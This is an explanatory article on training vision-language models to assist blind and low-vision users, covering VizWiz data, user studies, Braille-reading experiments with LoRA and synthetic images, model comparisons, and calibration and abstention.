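# Training vision-language models in assistive skills and in signalling uncertainty

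## What do blind users ask of vision-language models, and what are the two kinds of training?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. For example, someone can photograph a tin and ask what is in it, and the model replies "chopped tomatoes". Many blind and low-vision people use VLMs daily to read labels, find things and check their surroundings without waiting for a sighted person to help.

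VLMs fall short in this role in two ways, and each needs its own kind of training. First, they lack some skills. A model may describe a street well but be unable to read Braille, for example. Developers can add a missing skill through targeted training, which means training an existing model further on examples of that skill. Second, when a model cannot answer properly, perhaps because the photograph cuts off the label or the model cannot read the script, it often guesses confidently when the user needs it to say that it cannot answer. Training against such guesses changes when the model answers and how firmly, but not what it can read.

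By late 2026 these assistants are ordinary consumer products. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists Be My AI, Seeing AI and TapTapSee among the automated tools that blind and low-vision people regularly use, alongside services that connect them with a human. Seeing AI is a free app that reads text, describes photos and identifies products, according to Microsoft's *Seeing AI* page. Aira, a Californian company, has connected users with trained human assistants through the phone camera for more than a decade. It now has AI models for the same work, also available through Meta's smart glasses, according to Semafor's *How AI is making assistance for the visually impaired more accessible* (2026). Aira is keeping its few hundred human agents. Its chief executive, Troy Otillio, said some tasks are still too difficult for the AI, such as telling a user how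 many stairs are left in a staircase.

Google worked with Aira too. Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* page describes a prototype called Visual Interpreter, which testers use under live human oversight. Guided Vision, a public feature of Google's Gemini app on Android, describes what is in the camera's view and gives spoken help with aiming the camera. Google tells people not to rely on it for navigation or detecting obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *Guided Vision brings Gemini real-time visual assistance for accessibility*.

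### How a VLM turns a photograph into an answer

A typical VLM has three parts. An image encoder, itself a neural network, divides the picture into a grid of small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch shows. A connector, often a network of only a layer or two, converts these vectors into the form in which the language model takes in words. The language model then works on a single sequence: the image vectors, followed by the question in tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next token, selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step until it reaches an end marker. For an image v, a question q and an answer of n tokens, the probability of the whole answer is

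p(y₁ … yₙ | v, q) = p(y₁ | v, q) × p(y₂ | v, q, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | v, q, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

If the encoder loses the small print on a packet, the language model cannot recover it, however capable it is, and can only guess something likely. The procedure also has no built-in step that stops it when the picture lacks the answer. If a user photographs the wrong side of a milk carton and asks for the use-by date, the model still computes a probability for every possible next token. Depending on how it was trained, it may well give a plausible date a higher probability than "I can't see a date".

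### The stages of training

In pretraining, the language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Each step compares the model's predicted probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights (the model's internal numbers) to make that token more probable. The image encoder usually learns from pictures paired with captions, and further training on images with text joins the encoder to the language model. The combined model can caption a picture or continue a paragraph, but it does not reliably do what a user asks.

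Instruction tuning supplies that. It uses the same method of adjustment, but on requests paired with good responses, such as a photograph, a question about it and the reply a helpful person would give.

Fine-tuning on one skill uses a still narrower set of material, such as a few thousand images of Braille with their transcriptions. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computation and can make the model worse at what it already does well, so developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W, LoRA uses W + BA instead, where B might be 4,096 × 64 and A 64 × 4,096. Training then adjusts about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or roughly 3%. To see what the training added, researchers compare the fine-tuned model's score with the original model's zero-shot score, which is measured with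 no examples of the task in the prompt and no training for the test.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a rule or a second model gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes the higher-rewarded answers more probable. Developers decide what to reward instead of writing ideal answers for the model to copy. If a correct answer gets 1 and everything else gets 0, an honest "I can't tell" gets the same reward as a wrong guess.

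### Photographs taken without seeing the frame

Blind photographers cannot check on the screen whether the label is in the shot. Their photos may be blurry, dark, blocked by a finger, or missing half the object. VizWiz is the standard collection of such photos. According to *From Image to Language* (2023), it goes back to a phone app that Bigham and colleagues proposed in 2010, in which paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk answered users' questions about their photos.

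Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, made a dataset from the app's archive. Over four years, 11,045 people had used the app to ask 72,205 questions, each with a photograph and a spoken recording. The researchers kept only the questions that users had agreed to share, transcribed the recordings, and removed pictures that might expose faces, addresses or bank details. The published dataset has 31,173 questions, each with ten new answers from crowd workers.

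The questions are short (the median is five words) and practical. The most common is "What is this?" Others ask whether a foundation contains sunscreen, what temperature the oven is set to, what type of pills these are, or who a letter is for. Many cannot be answered from the picture. Crowd workers could reply "unsuitable image" when the photograph was too poor, or "unanswerable" when it did not contain what the question asked about. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the ten replies were one of these two. A separate count in the same paper, by type of answer, gives 34.6%. The share may have been higher among the raw photographs, because the privacy filter erred towards removing blurry ones.

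Gurari and colleagues took three leading systems of the time, trained on ordinary web photographs, and tested them on VizWiz before and after fine-tuning on it. Accuracy rose from about 0.14 to 0.47, compared with 0.75 for human answers. Most of the gain came from unanswerable questions, where accuracy rose from about 0.07 to 0.78. On questions that call for a name, a description or text, it rose only from about 0.15 to 0.29.

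This is weaker evidence than it seems that declining is the easier thing to teach. These systems picked from a fixed list of frequent answers instead of writing answers token by token, and the list they had learned from web photographs fitted blind people's questions badly. In VizWiz, "unanswerable" is the most common answer, so a system that gives that answer whenever the picture looks difficult will do well on unanswerable questions but lose points on others.

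Another test measured how well systems could rank questions by how likely they were to be unanswerable. The best system, which used both the picture and the question, reached an average precision of 71.7 out of 100. The only tool publicly available at the time scored 30.6, barely more than a random ranking would, given how many of the questions are unanswerable. A system using only the picture scored 64, and Gurari and colleagues attributed the picture's predictive value to poor image quality. Detecting blur is useful, but it does not identify questions that are unanswerable because a sharp photograph shows the wrong side of a box.

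### What users report

Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, surveyed 106 people about AI as a visual assistant. Blind participants helped design the questions. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and filtered for members registered as having no vision. They removed responses from people who passed the filter but turned out to have no visual impairment.

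Of the remaining participants, 87% said they used, or would consider using, AI models as visual assistants, and 9% said no. Inaccuracy was a leading complaint, including misidentified objects and faces, wrong directions, and false information. People also described models that missed the context of a scene or failed on dim and blurred pictures. When the same participants rated five problems, they rated misinformation as the most common, followed by language difficulties. Most were willing to use AI to describe images and answer questions about them, but they were divided on using it for navigation.

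The 87% combines current users with people who were only open to the idea, so it is not an adoption rate for blind people. The survey's introduction also addressed those who already "use AI models like ChatGPT or Gemini as visual assistants". The figure pools answers from blind and low-vision people. Someone with low vision can sometimes check a doubtful answer by holding a packet to the light, so the figure may not hold for people who can't. Karamolegkou and colleagues warn against broad generalisation.

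*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information (2026)* comes closer to everyday use, with a two-week diary study of 20 blind and low-vision people using a VLM-based app. The app gave incorrect answers to 22.2% of requests and abstained on 10.8%. Participants nonetheless rated it an average of 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness and 4.13 for satisfaction. Many errors may have gone unnoticed, since participants often could not see what the answers were about. It is also possible that most errors were harmless, or that users valued quick answers enough to tolerate some wrong ones. People do check answers by taking a second photograph or getting a second opinion, but this takes effort, and they first need a reason to doubt the answer.

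Users want answers that are specific as well as correct. Someone who asks whether the hob is on, for example, has little use for a paragraph about the kitchen. Mirchandani (2026), in *AI can describe a picture*, reports a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI often gave blind users lengthy answers instead of the specific detail they needed.

### Evidence gaps and knowledge gaps

A model may be unable to answer a question for two reasons. The first is an evidence gap, where the image lacks the needed information, so no viewer could answer. For example, one VizWiz question is "When is the expiration date?", and the crowd workers agreed that the photograph did not allow an answer. The second is a knowledge gap, where the image holds the information but the model cannot read or interpret it. Suppose a user sends a sharp, well-lit photograph of a medicine box with a Braille label and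 asks, "What does the Braille say?" A Braille reader could answer from the picture, but a model that never learned Braille cannot. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that the VLMs they tested were poor at reading Braille.

The user needs different advice in each case. If there is an evidence gap, they should take another photograph, for example after turning the box round, stepping back or switching on a light. A better photograph won't help with a knowledge gap, so the user should try another tool or ask a person. If the model says only "I can't answer that", the user has to guess which kind of gap it is.

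The distinction also matters for training. People can label evidence gaps once for every model. The VizWiz crowd workers did roughly this, though ten hurried workers may give up on a smudged label that a patient expert could read. Knowledge gaps differ from model to model. The Braille photograph is a knowledge gap for some VLMs but not others, and targeted training can close the gap in an afternoon. To teach a model to recognise its knowledge gaps, developers have to test that particular model to find them, and test it again whenever its skills change.

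### Abstention and calibration

A model can signal uncertainty by abstaining, which means declining to answer because the evidence or its own ability is insufficient. Abstention is easy to overdo. A model that declines every question avoids misleading users but doesn't help them, so any count of good refusals should be reported with a count of over-abstentions, which are refusals of questions the model could have answered correctly.

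A model can also answer and attach a degree of confidence. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers marked "80% sure" are correct.

A more accurate model can be less well calibrated. For example, two models might each try to identify the medicine in 100 photographs. Model A gets 90 right but is poorly calibrated. It states 99% confidence every time, so a user can't tell its ten errors from its correct answers. Model B gets only 69 right but is perfectly calibrated. It gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, of which 57 are correct, and 40 with 30% confidence, of which 12 are correct. A user who acts only on Model B's confident answers meets three errors in 60, half the error rate of Model A, but has to identify the other 40 medicines some other way. If Model B abstained on those 40, the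 12 it would have identified correctly would be over-abstentions.

Good calibration does not guarantee a useful signal. If Model A had stated 90% confidence every time, its calibration would have been perfect, but the user could not have picked out the ten wrong answers. The confidence has to be lower on the wrong answers. Developers cannot simply read this confidence off the token probabilities, because those measure how likely a particular wording is, and the probability of a correct answer may be split among several wordings.

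People who work on assistive VLMs sometimes claim that signalling uncertainty is harder to train than accuracy and matters more. Either claim could be true without the other. The first is that it is harder to train a VLM to signal that it lacks an answer than to train it in a missing skill, such as reading Braille. The second is that a reliable signal helps a user who cannot check the reply more than a further gain in accuracy would.

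## Can a model be taught to read Braille?

Braille reading is a useful test of targeted training because most VLMs start with almost none of the skill and each image has one correct transcription, which makes the model's output easy to check. A model that reads Braille would also help people who can't read it fluently. *Learning to Read Braille* (Jangra, Gawane and colleagues, 2026) mentions that these include many teachers who check students' work and relatives who want to read a note. People who lose their sight as adults may also be unable to read the Braille labels on their medicine boxes.

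A model can be taught to read Braille. Jangra and colleagues trained a small model on artificial pictures of Braille, and it then transcribed 87% of their photographs of uncontracted Braille without error. A 2025 experiment had already reported success, but only on artificial pictures, and its training method fails on almost every real photograph.

### The six-dot cell

A Braille character is a cell with room for six raised dots, in two columns of three. The positions are numbered 1 to 3 down the left column and 4 to 6 down the right. Each position either has a dot or doesn't, so there are 2⁶ = 64 patterns, including the blank cell used as a space. The letter a is dot 1 alone, b is dots 1 and 2, and c is dots 1 and 4.

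Sixty-four patterns are too few to give every letter, capital, digit and punctuation mark its own, so many cells have more than one meaning. The digits use the same cells as the letters a to j. After a number sign, a means 1 and f means 6, so a number sign followed by a and f is 16. Another sign makes the next letter a capital.

Uncontracted Braille, or Grade 1, spells words out letter by letter. Contracted Braille, or Grade 2, is used in most English books and signs and has short forms for common words and groups of letters. For example, a "c" standing alone means "can", one cell means "the", and "she" takes two cells, one for "sh" and one for "e". Jangra and colleagues found that contraction reduced the number of cells by about 20% in a sample of 20,000 texts. Contraction also makes Braille harder to decode, since the same cell can mean different things depending on what surrounds it.

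### Braille supplied as text

A computer can store Braille as text rather than as an image. Unicode has a character for each Braille cell. Braille ASCII uses one ordinary keyboard character per cell, so "#af" means 16 and "!" means "the". A program that translates such text receives the cells already identified and in order, so it only has to work out what they mean.

*BrailleBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) converted 5,570 existing questions into Braille text and gave them to six language models. The questions cover arithmetic, competition mathematics, everyday reasoning and combining facts from several places. The instructions stayed in English, and the models got no key to the Braille code. Jangra and colleagues' collection of photographs has the same name but is unrelated.

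Claude Opus 4.8 did best. On school arithmetic it scored 97.3% in English, 89.8% in uncontracted Braille and 67.9% in contracted Braille. On everyday reasoning the three scores were 88.6%, 86.9% and 34.6%. Part of the drop to 34.6% came from empty replies, which Opus returned for 54.7% of the contracted questions. Zhang and colleagues could not tell why. On arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B, a model with freely downloadable weights, fell from 95.1% in English to 7.3% even in uncontracted Braille.

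The uncontracted test is easier than it sounds, because Braille ASCII leaves most letters as they are. One question begins "janet's ducks lay #af eggs per day4". Numbers cause much of the difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues asked five of the models to transcribe short items, all five read most uncontracted words correctly, but only Opus could handle numbers. The other four got between 10% and 37% of them right. For whole sentences in contracted Braille, Opus got 2% exactly right, or 28% with punctuation ignored. The others got none exactly right, and at most 10% with punctuation ignored.

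Scores also depend on how the Braille is encoded. Opus scored zero on every task when the same cells were written in Unicode, and nearly every model scored zero when they were written as lists of dot numbers. A high score on Braille ASCII is therefore poor evidence that a model knows which dots make which letter. Adding a table of letters, signs and common contractions to the prompt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score on uncontracted arithmetic questions from 34% to 73%, but lowered Opus's score on the contracted ones from 63% to 30%. The lack of a table therefore doesn't fully explain the models' trouble with contracted Braille.

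Training has helped with text too. In *BrailleLLM*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5 7B on Chinese and English Braille, including passages mixed with formulas. Chinese Braille records syllables, and one sequence may correspond to more than a dozen different characters, so the model has to choose by context. An ordinary tokenizer also splits Braille ASCII into meaningless pieces, so Huang and colleagues gave common Braille sequences their own tokens, 1,152 for Chinese and 6,000 for English.

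A new token normally starts with an arbitrary vector, so the model has to learn its meaning from scratch. Huang and colleagues instead gave each English Braille token a copy of the vector for the word it stands for, and each Chinese Braille token the average of the vectors for its syllable. These vectors already carried approximate meanings, so training could focus on context. After 10,000 examples, the model's character error rate in converting Braille to Chinese was about 5%. The model cannot take photographs as input.

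### Braille in a picture

To read Braille from a photograph, a VLM must first find the dots. Embossed dots are usually the same colour as the paper, so only highlights and shadows reveal them, and these change with the light. The model must also work out where each cell begins, which is difficult because empty positions leave no mark on the paper. A lone dot can be an a, a comma, an apostrophe or a capital sign, depending on which of the cell's six positions it occupies.

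Missing one dot can change a letter. Jangra and colleagues trained a model that misread "staff only" as "stabf only". The letter f is dots 1, 2 and 4, and b is dots 1 and 2, so missing dot 4 would produce this mistake. A model can use context to correct some of these errors, but context can also lead it to invent a likely phrase when it cannot see the dots at all.

Karamolegkou and colleagues tested whether VLMs could read Braille and whether one could learn to. They converted English sentences to Braille, letter for letter, and drew the result as images. They then distorted the images, for instance by blurring, rotating or slanting them or changing the contrast or colours, to imitate the flaws in photographs taken by blind people. One image could have several of these distortions. The test used 3,009 sentences from two translation collections, FLORES-200 and NTREX-128.

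Their measure was chrF++, which gives partial credit by comparing short runs of text. The runs are one to six characters long, plus single words and pairs of words. Precision, P, is the share of runs in the model's output that also occur in the correct text. Recall, R, is the share of runs in the correct text that the model reproduced. Averaged over the different lengths, these give

chrF++ = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

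The formula gives recall more weight than precision, so leaving text out lowers the score more than adding text that isn't there. With a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, the score is 64. With the two values swapped, it is 82. A perfect transcription scores 100. Two unrelated English sentences share plenty of letters and letter pairs, so a score of 10 does not mean that the model read a tenth of the sentence.

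Before any training, seven of the eight models averaged between 2.0 and 9.9, as one would expect from models that cannot read Braille and write something else instead. One of them replied that the content already appeared to be in English. The eighth, Qwen2-VL, averaged 73.8, which surprised the researchers. They do not explain where it had picked up the skill.

### Training Llama on drawn Braille

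For the training experiment, Karamolegkou and colleagues chose Llama-3.2-Vision, which has 11 billion weights, because it was good with printed text but scored only 8.5 on Braille. They trained it for one pass on images made from 100,000 other English sentences, with each image's English text as the target.

They trained it with LoRA. For an input x, a layer with frozen weights W and added matrices B and A computes

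h = Wx + (α/r) × BAx

The matrix A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands these to the size of the layer's output. The rank, r, limits how complicated the change to the layer can be, and α is a fixed number that scales the addition. B usually starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes B.

Suppose W takes in 4,096 numbers and puts out 1,024. It then has 4,096 × 1,024 = 4,194,304 weights. At rank 32, A has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 values and B has 1,024 × 32 = 32,768. Training adjusts these 163,840 values, 3.9% as many as W has. At rank 256, the count rises to 1,310,720, or 31%.

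Karamolegkou and colleagues applied LoRA to every layer's key and value matrices, which help control what information passes between tokens. They tried ranks from 32 to 256, with α set to either twice or half the rank. All eight combinations worked, with average scores between 84.3 and 86.4. Raising the rank evidently added little, since rank 32 reached 85.4 in its better setting, one point below the best result at rank 256.

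The model also learned quickly. Its scores typically levelled off at around 30,000 training images. Each adjustment of the LoRA matrices used 64 images, so this took fewer than 500 adjustments. One H100, a processor common in AI data centres, was enough for each run. Karamolegkou and colleagues concluded that a VLM can learn to read Braille in images from a moderate number of examples, and expected developers to add Braille to the general training of future models.

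The transcription scores support them for drawn Braille, but don't show how many sentences the model got completely right. When Jangra and colleagues repeated the experiment, their model transcribed 55% of 1,000 held-out sentences exactly. That may be accurate enough for following a story, but not for copying down a dose of medicine.

### Answering questions about Braille paragraphs

Karamolegkou and colleagues also claimed that a VLM can learn to answer questions about a paragraph of Braille. They tested this with SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Its second version, from 2018, deliberately includes questions that the paragraph does not answer. They drew the paragraphs as Braille, fine-tuned Llama on about 130,000 questions and tested it on 11,900. They prompted the model to output "unanswerable" if there was no answer.

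Across the eight LoRA settings, between 49.7% and 50.2% of replies matched the expected answer exactly. The paper presents this as similar to the transcription result. It looks much weaker next to the make-up of the test. The development set of SQuAD 2.0, whose size matches, has 11,873 questions, of which 5,945 are unanswerable. A model that never looked at the picture and always replied "unanswerable" would therefore score

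5,945 / 11,873 = 50.1%

Karamolegkou and colleagues do not report this baseline, which can be calculated from the counts in the dataset. They also do not report a separate score for the answerable questions, which would show whether the model had read any Braille. The total score does not show this, because a model that read some Braille and got about half of the answerable and half of the unanswerable questions right would have the same total as one that read none and declined every question.

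They found that the model scored about as well on long paragraphs as on short ones, and took this as a sign that it coped with length. But a model that always gave the same reply would also score about the same at every length, unless the share of unanswerable questions varied with length. The scores also differ little across settings, which fits that explanation too. They are not all exactly 50.1%, so the trained models must sometimes have given a different reply.

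The exact-match score doesn't show whether the model understood the paragraphs. Llama could clearly learn to read single sentences in drawn Braille, and some of that skill may have carried over to longer passages. If the model did decline nearly every question, it learned in training to abstain on almost all the questions it should have answered.

### From drawn dots to photographs

Until October 2026, it was unclear whether a model trained on drawn Braille could read real Braille. Jangra and colleagues collected 259 pictures of embossed paper, printed Braille, signs and labels from websites and books. Two annotators transcribed each picture and checked each other's work. The Braille is uncontracted in 215 pictures and contracted in 44. Most of the texts are short, and the uncontracted ones have a median length of nine characters.

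They then repeated the 2025 training on the images that Karamolegkou and colleagues had released, using the same Llama model and LoRA. The resulting model got 55% of held-out drawn sentences exactly right, but it transcribed only one of the 215 uncontracted photographs correctly and none of the contracted ones. It often produced long invented passages, and correcting its output on the uncontracted photographs would have taken about 22 edits for every character in the original text. When they trained all the weights of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, it got 96% of the drawn sentences exactly right but only 3.3% of the uncontracted photographs.

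Jangra and colleagues' remedy was to make 276,717 better artificial images from English web text, which they converted to Braille with Liblouis, an open-source translator. Their program drew each dot as a small bump on textured paper, lit from a random direction. It took the dot sizes and spacing from about 3,000 measurements of real photographs outside the test set, then added blur, shadow, tilt and noise. About half the texts used contracted Braille. In a quarter of them the program scrambled the letters, so the model had to read every cell instead of guessing a word from its neighbours.

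With these images, the same Llama model, trained with the same LoRA method, scored 72% to 76% across all 259 photographs. Qwen3.5-2B, again with all its weights trained, got 87% of the uncontracted photographs and 61% of the contracted ones exactly right. Neither model's training set included real photographs of Braille.

The new images differed from the old ones in several ways, so the comparison does not show which change mattered most. One possibility is the length of the texts. The 2025 sentences averaged 83 characters, and a model that has only seen full sentences may write a full sentence when shown a two-word sign. Jangra and colleagues found some evidence that length matters when they made another 500,000 images by the same process, with texts averaging 148 characters. Qwen3.5-2B got 73% of all the photographs right when trained on these, compared with 83% when trained on the shorter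 texts. Adding 15,000 short examples brought it back to 82%.

So text length matters, but it can't explain a drop to 3%. The model trained on the longest texts still read most of the photographs. The look and spacing of the dots probably mattered more.

The 500,000-image model also beat the other model on the drawn sentences from 2025, by 63% to 42%. A developer who used that test to choose between them would have picked the one that was worse at reading real Braille. Developers who teach any skill with artificial images face the same risk, because a high score on more images of the same kind may say little about how well a model will do on photographs.

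Jangra and colleagues looked at photographs in their test set when deciding which distortions to include, which may have somewhat inflated their results. But they also checked 142 pictures from a single children's book in uncontracted Braille that was not in the test set. Qwen3.5-2B got 94% of these exactly right, and the Llama model trained on the 2025 images got none.

### How well current models read Braille

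Jangra and colleagues also gave the photographs to leading general-purpose models, with a one-line request to decode the Braille. Two of the systems, Claude Code and Codex, let a model run commands, which the models used to crop, enlarge and filter the picture before answering. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each system transcribed without error.

| System | Uncontracted (215) | Contracted (44) |
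|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 88.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on the new images | 87.0 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 62.8 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.0 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.2 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision, trained on the 2025 images | 0.5 | 0 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model, can now read over half the photographs of uncontracted Braille with no help, nearly five times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. Most other general models still read almost none. Contracted Braille remains difficult for all the models.

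GPT-5.6 Sol went from 11% to 63% on uncontracted Braille when it could process the picture with tools in Codex, which suggests that much of its trouble was in seeing the dots. In Claude Code, the tools only produced enlarged or cleaned-up views, and the model read the Braille from those itself. Reading a picture this way takes about three minutes, which is slow for someone standing in front of a door sign, and costs more than 50 cents. The trained Qwen model needs a single pass and has only 2 billion weights.

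The results for contracted Braille should be read with caution. The test used only 44 photographs, and the gap between Qwen and Claude Code is nine of them. Nine of Claude Code's transcriptions were wrong only in the spacing between words, which a listener might not notice. The contracted texts are also about six times as long as the uncontracted ones on average, which gives a model more chances to make mistakes, so the contractions may not explain the whole drop.

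### When the model misreads the dots

Many of the wrong transcriptions were fluent English, so someone who doesn't read Braille can't tell them from correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "can" for 14 unrelated photographs, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered "hello world" for eight. Even Claude Code sometimes supplied a sentence from another page of the same book.

GPT-6.1 Sol, by contrast, returned nothing for 30 of the uncontracted photographs and 22 of the contracted ones. Jangra and colleagues point out that a user who gets a blank at least knows something has gone wrong. The user still can't tell whether to take a better picture or ask someone else. The researchers did not establish why the model returned blanks.

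The trained Qwen model gave a transcription for all 259 photographs, and 29 of these had mistakes beyond formatting and spacing. Most of the mistakes were small, but even a small mistake can change the meaning of a passage, as when the model replaced "like to" with "cannot". Its training included no examples of declining to transcribe. Every artificial image had a complete transcription as its target, however blurred or dark the image was, so each training update made the model more likely to produce text.

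No experiment has yet shown how these models respond to illegible dots. Jangra and colleagues removed ambiguous and unreliable pictures from their test set, and did not prompt the models to report text they couldn't read. They also tested only English, using pictures from websites and books. A blind person's photograph of a worn label, half out of the frame, could be much harder to read.

The SQuAD experiment included "unanswerable" as a reply for questions whose answer is not in the paragraph. The pictures in those cases show all the dots, so a model has to read the Braille to know that it should decline. When dots are worn or missing, a model instead has to notice that it cannot read the text.

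## Which other assistive skills improve with targeted training?

Training also makes models better at reading printed text and at captioning and answering questions about everyday photographs, but the evidence is weaker than for Braille. Researchers tested the same models on Braille before and after training, so they could attribute the improvement to the training. Many of the figures for other skills compare different models, which differ in many ways besides their training in the skill. For recognising assistive objects and judging where things are, most of the figures measure how well models do before any such training.

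In *@BENCH*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues asked seven blind and low-vision people to rate eight assistive functions from 1 to 5 for interest, frequency of use and importance, giving a maximum total of 15. Reading text came first with an average of 13.4, followed by recognising objects (11.6) and answering questions about the surroundings (10.4). Avoiding obstacles got 8.1 and estimating distances indoors 8.0. Seven people are too few to settle the order, and the low score for obstacles may only mean that a cane or guide dog already does that job.

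### Reading printed text

*Benchmarking and Evaluating Generative Large Vision Language Models Against Traditional OCR*, a University of Delaware study by Mills, compared GPT-5 Mini and Qwen2-VL with two conventional text-recognition programs, Apple Vision OCR and Tesseract, on a subset of VizWiz that involves reading text. Mills then used LoRA to fine-tune the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL and compared the fine-tuned model with the original.

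Mills reports that the VLMs did much better than the conventional programs, and that small fine-tuned models could match or beat proprietary ones. The abstract gives no scores, so it does not show how much of Qwen2-VL's performance came from fine-tuning. The training and test photographs also came from the same collection, so it is unclear how the model would do on other people's pictures.

The comparison with conventional programs tests more than reading, because VizWiz contains answers to questions rather than full transcriptions. A VLM receives the question and can pick out the use-by date, while Tesseract returns whatever text it finds. Mills accepted any reply that contained the expected answer, so Tesseract could be marked correct if the date appeared somewhere in its output. A VLM that named two products could also be marked correct when only one was right.

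Jiang and colleagues trained a model called @MODEL from scratch to read printed words. It has 62 million weights, about a thirtieth as many as Mills's Qwen2-VL, and learned from almost 16 million artificial images of text. On 7,507 images from six standard collections of real-world text, it read 90.0% of the words correctly, with scores ranging from 84.4% to 97.1% across the collections. The skill therefore carried over from artificial training images to real ones, as it did with the better artificial Braille.

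Much of this accuracy depended on how the model wrote its answers. With a standard vocabulary of about 50,000 word pieces, it got 82.4% right. Spelling out words one character at a time raised this to 86.7%, and restricting the vocabulary as well raised it to 90.0%. Word pieces carry information about meaning, but a model hardly needs that information to copy a word from a sign. BrailleLLM's longer tokens suited the different task of using context to choose between possible words.

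The test was also simpler than reading a food packet. Each picture usually contained one piece of text, typically shorter than 15 characters. Someone looking for an allergen needs the model to read dozens of small words and find the relevant one. One participant in the user study said existing systems have trouble selecting the right target, and wanted a tool that could read door and street signs beyond arm's reach.

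### Answering everyday questions

Karamolegkou and colleagues tested nine VLMs on VizWiz questions in English, then translated 500 of the questions and their answers into 34 other languages. They translated automatically, with human checks. Their measure gives credit for agreeing with the ten crowd workers who answered each question. In its simplest form, if n of the ten gave the same answer as the model, the model scores

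accuracy = min(n / 3, 1)

An answer earns a third of a point if only one worker gave it and a full point if three or more did. "Unanswerable" is scored like any other answer. The table shows the average scores in per cent.

| Model | English | 34 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 75.6 | 16.9 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 72.2 | 30.7 |
| InternVL2.5 | 65.1 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 61.9 | 44.9 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 59.0 | 36.5 |
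| LLaVA-v1.6 | 54.8 | 40.8 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 52.9 | 29.6 |
| Idefics3 | 45.7 | 30.4 |
| Molmo | 40.2 | 28.6 |

PaliGemma and MiniCPM-V, which had VizWiz questions in their training data, score highest in English. The other seven models average 54%, about 20 points lower. In the other languages, those seven average 36%, and PaliGemma and MiniCPM-V both score below that.

The comparison can't show whether the VizWiz training produced PaliGemma's 20-point lead, because the models also differ in their image encoders, language models and other training data. PaliGemma might have led without VizWiz. Testing this would require training PaliGemma twice, with and without the VizWiz questions, and keeping everything else the same.

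Even if VizWiz accounts for the whole lead, the models may not have become better at recognising what is in a picture. The test questions come from the same app as the training questions, and crowd workers answered both under the same instructions. A model can therefore pick up the workers' habits, such as giving very short answers and replying "unanswerable" when a picture is blurred.

The drop in other languages is also hard to interpret. PaliGemma and MiniCPM-V often replied in English even when instructed to use the language of the question. If the expected answer is a book title in Greek, the English title scores nothing, even though the model has read the cover. In one example, a model gave the correct title in English, but when asked in Greek it replied that the question had no answer. The photograph was the same, so the model failed to handle the language, but a blind Greek speaker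 would still not get the title.

A second test by Karamolegkou and colleagues, on captions, gives a reason not to assume that VizWiz training caused the drop. PaliGemma scored highest on ordinary VizWiz photographs, with 81.0, but only 55.0 on 324 photographs that called for cultural knowledge, such as recognising a South Korean coin. MiniCPM-V fell only from 78.0 to 74.8. LLaVA-v1.6 and Molmo fell by 20 and 24 points, although neither had scored highest on the ordinary photographs.

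### Learning several tasks at once

An assistive model needs many skills, and training it in one can affect the others. Jiang and colleagues measured this by training @MODEL on five tasks separately, then on all five together. The tasks were reading text, answering VizWiz questions, captioning VizWiz photographs, estimating the distance to every point in a picture, and panoptic segmentation, which means outlining and labelling every object and surface.

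| Task and measure | Trained on this task alone | Trained on all five |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text, % correct | 90.0 | 80.1 |
| VizWiz questions, % accuracy | 49.1 | 53.7 |
| VizWiz captions, CIDEr | 45.1 | 52.5 |
| Segmentation, panoptic quality | 39.2 | 38.5 |
| Distance, error in metres (lower is better) | 0.386 | 0.425 |

CIDEr scores a caption by comparing it with several that people wrote, giving more weight to distinctive phrases. Panoptic quality combines how many objects the model finds with how accurately it outlines them.

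This is a fairer comparison than the one between PaliGemma and its rivals, because the model's design and size stay the same. Joint training improved question answering and captioning but lowered the text-reading score by almost ten points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that answering questions and writing captions both depend on understanding the scene, so training on one helps the other. A simpler explanation may be that both tasks use VizWiz photographs, so the joint model had more training on pictures taken by blind people.

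They blame the loss in text reading on the difficulty of balancing the tasks. Images of text make up 99.4% of the combined training set. If training samples each task in proportion to its share of the data, the model gets very little training on anything else. If training samples all tasks equally, the model gets much less training on images of text than a model trained only to read text.

Jiang and colleagues trained @MODEL from scratch, so the results don't show what would happen if developers added a skill to an existing VLM. A model with billions of weights may also have more capacity for several skills. But developers who follow Karamolegkou and colleagues' suggestion to add Braille to a model's general training should retest its other skills afterwards, because the skill that declined most in this experiment was the one the blind and low-vision participants had rated highest.

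### Recognising assistive objects

Blind people own things that rarely appear in photographs on the web. One is a liquid level indicator, which hangs on the rim of a cup and beeps when the drink nears the top. When Karamolegkou and colleagues showed the model a video of one and asked what type of assistive measuring device it was, the model misidentified it as a "measuring cup".

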